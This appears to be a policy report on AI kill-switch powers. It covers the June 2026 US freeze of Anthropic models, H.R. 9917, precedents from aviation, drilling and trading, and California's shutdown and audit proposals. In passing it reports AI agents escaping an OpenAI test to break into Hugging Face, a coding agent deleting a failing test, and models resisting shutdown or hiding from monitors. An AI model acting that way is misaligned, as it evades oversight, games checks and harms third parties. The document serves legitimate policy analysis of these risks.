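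The order also took a tool away from defenders, while hackers using other models could carry on as before. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, that export control cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using these models for defence. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that the order, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, may have excluded some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

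Contracts offered customers little help. Spencer Fane notes that they typically provide credits for a short outage and a right to terminate after a very long one, and this eighteen-day outage fell in between.

The order would probably have done much more damage if the government had waited. Customers had barely begun to rely on Fable 5, and Anthropic's older models kept running. A hospital that had relied on one model for a year could not have switched so easily. So if a model needs to be stopped, there is good reason to do it in the first week.

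### Grounding an aircraft

The United States has stopped dangerous machines at short notice before, under laws written for the purpose. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order.

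Like Lutnick, the FAA acted without holding a hearing first. But it published the order the same day and explained that evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking suggested the two crashes might share a cause. It also provided for a safe stop by letting aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing and letting airlines apply to move empty aircraft to storage or repair.

The grounding lasted twenty months. In August 2020 the FAA published the repairs it proposed to require and invited comments. That November it lifted the ban and listed what airlines had to do before each aircraft carried passengers again: install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test a sensor system and make a test flight. Pilots also needed new training.

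The FAA's record is mixed, since it had certified the 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, while the FAA was still waiting for data to link the crashes. Having to give good reasons may make an agency act later.

### Halting drilling in the Gulf

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in Gulf of Mexico waters deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on thirty-three wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger, or why it had set the limit at 500 feet.

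The department issued a new suspension on 12 July, so the lawsuit did not keep the rigs drilling for long, but it did make the government give a longer justification. The new suspension defined the affected rigs by their equipment rather than by depth. In October the department lifted it, seven weeks early, for operators that met new safety rules.

Critics said the moratorium would destroy jobs, and early government projections supported them. In July the Interior Department estimated that it could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. A government report in September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000, partly because rig owners had kept many of their crews. A 2014 study of actual employment by the economist Joseph Aldy found a net gain in jobs in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly the oil-dependent ones.

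Aldy's result does not show that the moratorium was harmless. The spill, the moratorium and the clean-up, on which the oil company BP spent billions, all affected the same coast in the same months, and local employment figures can't cleanly separate their effects. For example, a welder who lost work on a rig might have found it on a clean-up boat. Counts of missing drilling permits also combine the moratorium's effect with that of the new safety rules. The department approved the first permit for a well of the suspended kind at the end of February 2011, more than four months after the moratorium ended, and operators had to satisfy those rules in the meantime.

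### Trigger, review and restart

The FAA publicly explained what had alarmed it, but Lutnick's letter gave no such explanation, so other developers could not tell from it whether their own models might be next. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent him twelve questions. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. The last question is central to the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic.

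Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree to the order either. Kessler explained that "is informed" letters, unlike ordinary licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A court could in principle have reviewed the order, as Feldman reviewed the moratorium. But the department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and a judge may well see no point in ruling on an order that no longer exists.

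The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but that procedure, which suits a company shipping chips to one foreign buyer, is no use for a service whose millions of foreign users would each need permission. In practice, daily talks produced the conditions for restarting. According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change", but it did not say which circumstances or promise a hearing.

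The model's return was fairly careful. A small group got access first, and government researchers tested the new safeguards before the public got the model back. Perez credits the episode for this, but a company facing the next such order would still have to guess at the steps.

There is a serious case for how the government acted. If officials believe that a model's safeguards have a flaw, explaining publicly what they found could help attackers find it too. Advance notice would give anyone who already knows about the flaw a last chance to use it. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources that the government cannot reveal. And if officials turn out to be wrong, losing access to one new model for a few weeks does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid.

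These arguments justify acting first and temporarily keeping the details from the public. They do not explain why Anthropic had no written account of the problem when the order arrived, even though it had to repair the safeguards. They also do not justify keeping the evidence from Congress, whose members had offered to discuss it in a classified meeting. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in statute. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a statutory power of that kind.

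The need for secrecy also faded quickly. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique and published its own description of the episode. Lutnick's announcement that day, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The department could by then have published an edited version of that evaluation at little risk, so that other developers could learn what the department expects of them.

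## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the federal government halt an AI system without relying on export law. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain a working means of stopping their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no access to a developer's servers and could not stop a system directly.

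### Which companies and systems it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. Because the test uses the market price, a developer with its own data centres can't avoid the bill by showing that it paid less. But the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold changes with cloud prices. Suppose a model took 50 million hours of processor time to develop. At $2.50 an hour, that comes to $125 million, and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1.80, the same work comes to $90 million, and the bill may no longer cover the model, depending on which date's price the government uses. The bill leaves that choice to the Secretary.

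The bill imposes duties on a company that runs such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. People who run a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*) that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, so businesses that only use AI need not worry.

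The revenue test could also exempt the newest models, however dangerous they are. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model first sold this year has no revenue from last year. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was released in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. This problem would not arise if "technology" means a whole product line, such as every version of Claude. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle which meaning applies, because it would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

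The bill mostly does not cover open-weight models. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports a CNBC interview in which Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them, because people who download a model can change whatever they like. He did not rule out including them in some form later. For now, a criminal could download a model that no American official can switch off.

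### What a company must be able to do

Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. Targeted suspension is the most precise of these. For example, if thousands of accounts start sending the same kind of request to probe hospital networks, the company could block that pattern without cutting off other users.

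CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures for use when there is credible evidence of a risk. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last option matters most for a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, because the hospital can carry on with a slightly worse tool. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), presents the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the bill would only make CISA consider requiring it.

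The bill would give CISA 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the switch before they get the guidance. The bill also does not mention drills. A company could design a shutdown procedure and file the paperwork without ever testing the procedure under realistic load, and nobody would know whether it worked until an emergency. CISA could probably demand a test under its proposed powers to investigate, but requiring one every year would be much better.

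### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
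- The system enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. None of the four applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, people attack a system, or provoke it into misbehaving, to find its weaknesses.

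These thresholds are badly matched. Unintended conduct must do enormous damage to count under the second heading, but a system that pursues an unintended goal counts under the fourth even if it harms no one. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program that fails a test might delete the test instead. This is annoying and fairly common, and on a literal reading it is a loss-of-control scenario that the company must report to the government within fifteen days of becoming aware of it. CISA presumably would not want thousands of such reports, but the bill sets no minimum severity to exclude them.

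The word "occurred" also narrows the power, because officials could act only after something had gone wrong. An attempt to hide something from a monitor would be enough, and that might come well before any damage. Lieu's office suggests a broader power when it describes one that covers any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

### From order to appeal

The Secretary would act through CISA's director and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, a test that does not include the harm the stop itself might do. CISA must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the Secretary has no express duty to consider it when issuing an order.

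After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, visiting the site if necessary. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the decision, though the bill sets no deadline.

A company that thinks the order is wrong has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. It should have an answer within five days, and if the Secretary does not reply, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The June order lasted eighteen days, so a company might well get its model back, or lose its customers, before a ruling.

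All this is much more than Anthropic had in June. The bill's largest omission is a process for ending an order. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show to resume service or who decides whether it has done so. Perez's survey found the same gap in every existing instrument.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" two recent incidents. In one, in July 2026, AI agents got out of an OpenAI test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agents combined an existing GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI called the test an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability.

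Without the testing exclusion, this would fairly clearly be a covered incident. OpenAI told the agents to hack, but it did not intend them to hack Hugging Face, and they broke a restriction by leaving the test environment without authorisation.

With the exclusion, the bill probably would not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill concerns systems that companies offer to third parties.

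The problem of the unreleased model may be the easier one to solve. A company must offer a system to outsiders to be covered, but the definition of covered technology does not include that requirement. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of the models it sells, and then owe the same duties for a model it has not released. At least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also already available to some outside partners.

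The testing exclusion is harder for the government to overcome. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the agents left that environment when they reached the open internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still a structured test even though it had gone wrong. A court could accept either argument.

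Excluding tests makes sense for trials that measure how a model responds to shutdown. A developer may run 10,000 trials in which it tells a model that a shutdown is coming and counts how often the model resists. If each failure required a report and exposed the company to an order, the company would have a reason to run fewer trials. But the known break-ins have come from tests. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, and Lieu cited such hacks on CNBC as a reason to pass the bill this year. If the exclusion covered only what a system does inside the test environment, it would protect honest testing and the bill would still apply to these cases.

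Even that might not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the agents to its own test only four days after Hugging Face had stopped them, and until then the Secretary would not have known whom to order. OpenAI would then have had fifteen days to file its report. The bill might have helped afterwards by making OpenAI preserve its records, or by keeping the model offline until somebody had checked the repairs.

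### The June order against Anthropic

In the other incident, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. None of the four triggers fits this incident well.

Nobody claimed that either model had resisted a shutdown, concealed anything or caused a disaster, so only loss of control remains. One of the bill's examples is a system that behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a high-stakes context, and the government could argue that Fable 5 did so when it answered requests that Anthropic meant it to refuse. But the system must also be pursuing an unintended goal, and a model that answers a forbidden question is pursuing the goal of the person who asked. The people who bypassed the safeguards were also researchers, and their work may have been structured testing.

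The government said it feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The bill deals mainly with machines that misbehave, rather than with people who misuse working ones. It requires companies to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as a risk, but the power to order a suspension applies only after an incident has occurred. A Secretary would have to stretch the bill's definition of loss of control considerably to repeat the June order.

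The bill does not repeal or limit the export-law powers the Commerce Department used in June. A government in a hurry could use them again and would find them easier to use, because they require no triggering event, no notice to users and no report to Congress. If Congress wants the new procedure to replace the improvised one, it will have to end this use of export law or attach the same safeguards to it.

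### Whether $20 million a day is enough

A company would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required abilities, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Whether the larger penalty deters a company depends on how much it would lose by obeying the order.

No audited figures show what the largest developers earn in a day. In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The maximum penalty is roughly a tenth of either daily figure. Annualised figures extrapolate from a short recent period to a full year, so they can overstate what a company will earn.

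For most orders, the fine should also be compared with the income a company would lose by obeying, rather than with its total revenue. A company that withdraws one model keeps the customers who switch to its older ones, and saves the cost of running the withdrawn model. Based on the Axios figure, obeying would cost OpenAI more than the fine only if the withdrawal reduced its daily income, after those savings, by more than about 10%. Withdrawing a minor model would not do that, but withdrawing the flagship easily could, and a company that considered only the fine would then keep the flagship running.

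The fine is far heavier for smaller companies. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, and the maximum daily fine is nearly fifteen times that amount. Capping the fine at a percentage of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does, would avoid this. Under that act, the maximum for a company with $70 billion in turnover would be $2.1 billion, which the American fine would take 105 days to reach.

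Companies would face other pressure to comply besides fines. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives who defied the judge would risk being held in contempt. Customers and investors might also leave a company that openly kept a rogue system running. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, but that order carried a threat of criminal penalties, and this bill does not.

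A more serious weakness is that the bill treats a violation caused by a technical defect as if it had not happened, provided the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This rule is sensible for a late form, but read literally, it also covers a company that receives an emergency order, finds that its off-switch does not work, and takes four weeks to fix it.

### The kill switch in automated trading

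Finance has had rules of this kind for more than a decade. Trading programs send orders to stock exchanges much faster than people can check them, and a faulty program can ruin its owner within hours. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. The broker must control these systems itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

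The EU's rules are closer to a literal kill switch. Since January 2018, standards accompanying its markets law, MiFID II, have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Exchanges must also have a kill function, so they can act if a firm cannot.

The SEC's rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. The SEC later found that a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. When the market opened, that server began running a disused function that kept sending orders because it did not detect when a customer's order was complete. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

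Staff were present the whole time. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. Engineers tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept running and losses mounted. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. It found that the firm lacked adequate automatic limits and a procedure to guide its staff in an emergency.

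The case suggests that a legal duty to control a machine does not guarantee control, and that people under pressure may stop the wrong thing. It also supports automatic limits, since a ceiling on Knight's total exposure could have ended the episode in the first minute or two, long before anyone understood it. The Kill Switch Act relies on a cabinet secretary who must first consult two other officials, and the three would probably need more than 45 minutes to get on the phone together.

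But trading is easier to control. Every order passes through an exchange, which can block it, whereas an AI agent can act on any website or server that accepts its requests. A trading limit is a number, and nobody has a comparable measure for a model that pursues the wrong goal. Cancelling an unexecuted order also does little harm to anyone else, while switching off a widely used model can disrupt thousands of businesses.

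The incentives also differ, because Knight was losing its own money and badly wanted to stop, while an AI developer may keep earning as its system harms other people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, but that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using one because they lose business in a shutdown. These incentives support the case for a government order more strongly than any example from the history of trading.

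### Objections to the bill

Among other criticisms in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he expects regulation to produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. This is plausible wherever inspectors check paperwork, and more so here because the Act requires no drills. It is less convincing as a reason to have no rule, because if Vermeer is right about incentives, companies were not competing to switch off their own products fastest anyway.

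Thierer also warns that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so the bill could put American ones at a disadvantage. The article in Reason gives the example of commercial drones, where it blames years of approvals and paperwork for America falling behind China. The comparison is weak because the bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. Lieu made a similar point on CNBC, saying "we don't slow down how they build their models". He then compared the bill to car crash testing, but that comparison fits poorly because manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them. Maintaining a shutdown system would probably cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue from one product. The risk of an order may cost more, because it could make a foreign hospital or bank hesitate to depend on an American model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill,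 instead expects developers who can reliably stop their agents to win customers in fields where mistakes are expensive.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 is clear enough about who decides, since it names the Secretary. Its provisions on what to shut off are reasonable for a model on the company's own servers. The criticism is largely right about when a shutdown is justified, because almost any malfunction could count as the pursuit of an unintended goal.

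Vague triggers are especially worrying if the person using them has other motives. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Any later administration would inherit it. Suppose a developer refuses a military contract, and a month later its model gives some users wrong advice about the power grid. An official looking for a pretext could say the model had acted contrary to instructions in a critical-infrastructure context and order it offline. The developer would probably win in court eventually. Thierer thinks such a switch is particularly dangerous for a communications technology, and he also raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears.

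The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shut down a model without any of this bill's safeguards, so rejecting the bill would not stop officials from doing so again. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". The reply is fair, but it would be stronger if the bill required the Secretary to give the company written reasons and gave each order an expiry date of the kind Perez proposes. Neither change would make a real emergency harder to handle.

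Other critics doubt that an order to one company would do much to stop an AI agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program running an agent can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. The program may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can run almost anywhere. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent. That seems too pessimistic, because the program needs working accounts with the other companies, and a weaker model may not manage the task. Still, an order under the bill goes to "the covered entity at issue", so the Secretary might have to send orders to one provider after another to stop a single agent.

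Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, argue that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the account. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several interventions at once by organisations that have to coordinate, possibly including some that had no part in building the model. The bill subjects only one kind of organisation to orders. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

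An unauthorized person could also trigger a shutdown. A security specialist told Computer Weekly that a shutdown mechanism at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. The bill does not explain how a company should check that an order is genuine. An engineer who gets an urgent message at three in the morning that appears to come from Homeland Security would need a quick way to verify it, and CISA could require one in its rules at little cost.

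### Rival bills and state law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, focuses on what happens before an emergency. An opinion article on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), describes the bill's requirements for transparency, risk management, audits and incident reporting, which increase with the size of the developer.

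The dispute over this bill is about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Federal law would then be a ceiling. If it required an audit every two years, no state could require one every year. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make federal law a floor instead, so it would override only weaker state laws. A week later, she had not published the revised bill text. Lieu would reject a ceiling and is drafting his own testing and audit bill.

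Developers have good reason to object to state-by-state regulation, since fifty sets of audit rules would be expensive to follow and might conflict. But if federal law barred states from setting stricter rules, they couldn't make up for a weak federal one. H.R. 9917 overrides only state rules that might force the disclosure of what companies tell Homeland Security. It leaves states free to create their own shutdown powers, which California is planning to do. A company could therefore receive a federal order to slow a model down and a state order to switch it off.

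Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The Kill Switch Act would require them to report covered incidents to Homeland Security within fifteen days. If both passed unchanged, a company might have to report the same incident to both departments.

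The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is much milder. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. These could help the many businesses that run agents but fall far below the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, though they would not stop a company that ignored them.

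Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid systems that surpass human intelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules, and create a new cabinet-level agency. MeriTalk reports that the bill was introduced on 3 September, while *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. The bill rests on the view that by the time a system is dangerous enough to need a kill switch, it may be too late to use one. If that is right, H.R. 9917 is close to useless against the worst case. But a pause would also hold back much harmless and valuable work because of a danger that nobody can yet measure. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted development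 paused.

### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again.

They would do so in a friendlier House. Democrats take control of it in January, and on 18 November they elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership. The Senate may be harder, as USA Today reported that some Republicans there oppose kill-switch bills. The president, whose June order avoided compulsory rules, would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. A delay would at least give the sponsors time to rewrite the testing exclusion.

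## California's proposals for audits and a state shutdown order

California may pass a law for shutting down AI models before Congress does. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to switch off their largest models. In November 2026 he released a report that recommends the same requirement and proposes letting state officials order a shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a state order could shut off a model for users worldwide.

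### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer also had to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026 and let the state's attorney general see the full report. The attorney general could ask a court to restrain a developer that broke the rules, but no official could order a shutdown directly.

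Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloadable model if somebody could later delete it. The final bill gave them little reason to worry, because its shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. This also meant that the duty would not have applied to a dangerous copy controlled by someone else.

Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message of 29 September 2024. He argued that because the bill selected models by size and cost, it would miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous and might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

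None of this is an argument against an off-switch itself. Newsom was right that size is a crude measure, because a small model trained on virus genetics could be more dangerous than a huge chatbot. But that is a reason to extend the law to the small model while still requiring the huge one's developer to have a way to stop it. A year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold.

### Disclosure without a duty to stop

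After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which adopted the principle "trust but verify" and favoured evaluation by outsiders.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. According to the Legislature's text, they must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

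California Assembly staff noted that the shutdown provision in an amended version of the bill was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer with no working off-switch could have complied by admitting it. The bill also required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the audits among the changes Wiener made to satisfy opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

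### The kill switch returns

On 18 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several outside organisations, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two proposals then under consideration, to place independent checkers inside AI companies and to make the companies develop an emergency shutoff.

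Newsom appointed Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, then produced an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. It recommends state safety standards, compulsory outside checks, faster incident reporting and the power to order a shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

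The summer's break-ins partly justify Newsom's change of mind, because he did not have this kind of evidence in 2024. His old complaint about thresholds still applies, since the new recommendations also concentrate on large developers. But the report improves the test for which developers count as large. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the report's view that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to qualify, whatever a company earns. The rules would then cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing, which neither SB 53's main duties nor the federal AI Kill Switch Act would do.

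Politics may also have played a part. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president and has promoted the recommendations in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation.

### From containment to a court

California might use the proposed power if, for example, a company in San Francisco discovered that agents running its newest model had broken into the networks of several hospitals and were still spreading.

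The company would have had to show well in advance that it could shut its models down. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would agree procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would periodically test these procedures and check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal bill requires no such tests. Including the cloud provider makes sense because it may be able to cut off a server that the developer can no longer reach.

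On the Monday, the company has the duty to contain the agents. If it revokes their passwords and they stop, the state has no need to intervene. The state can step in only when the company cannot or will not act.

To order a shutdown, officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the system, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on Anadolu Agency. California could act earlier than the federal bill allows, because that bill requires an incident to have already occurred. California's trigger is also harder to apply to a trivial malfunction, such as a coding agent deleting a test. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

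The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. In the hospital case, it might order the company to disable agents but leave ordinary chat running, so a doctor in another state could still use the model to summarise a patient's notes.

The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the judge granted the company a temporary injunction. That is a sensible balance. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running just by appealing. Without the option of an injunction, a mistaken order might ruin a company before any judge had read the evidence.

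Officials would withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. This goes further than the federal bill, which has no process for ending an order. However, a statute would need to define "passed". By Thursday the agents may be gone from the hospitals while the company still does not know why they broke in. If "passed" means only that the break-in has ended, the model would return with the same fault. The legislature could prevent this by requiring the company to show that it has found and fixed the cause, and by naming who decides whether it has.

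The report also acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable, and that a complete shutdown should be the last resort. If the agents had copied the model's weights to a server abroad, the copy would keep running even if the company fully obeyed the order.

A state shutdown order could also affect people who had no vote in electing the officials behind it. A hospital in Ohio, for example, could lose access to an AI model because of a decision in Sacramento. A developer would probably argue in court that California was regulating commerce in other states, and Congress could override the state power altogether. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help California's case but would not remove the objection.

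### Licensed auditors

California has two new laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors and standards for their independence. The November report's proposals would make such checks compulsory for large developers.

The state would set minimum standards. Licensed auditors would turn them into tests, run them throughout training, development and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. They would have a right to the model access they need. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their own research, a figure officials could cap if they decided to limit self-improvement. AVERI wants monitoring this to be auditors'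 first priority.

The weak point is that auditors depend on the companies they check. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Even an auditor that charges nothing can feel this pressure, because a laboratory can invite somebody else next time. A legal right of access would help reduce it.

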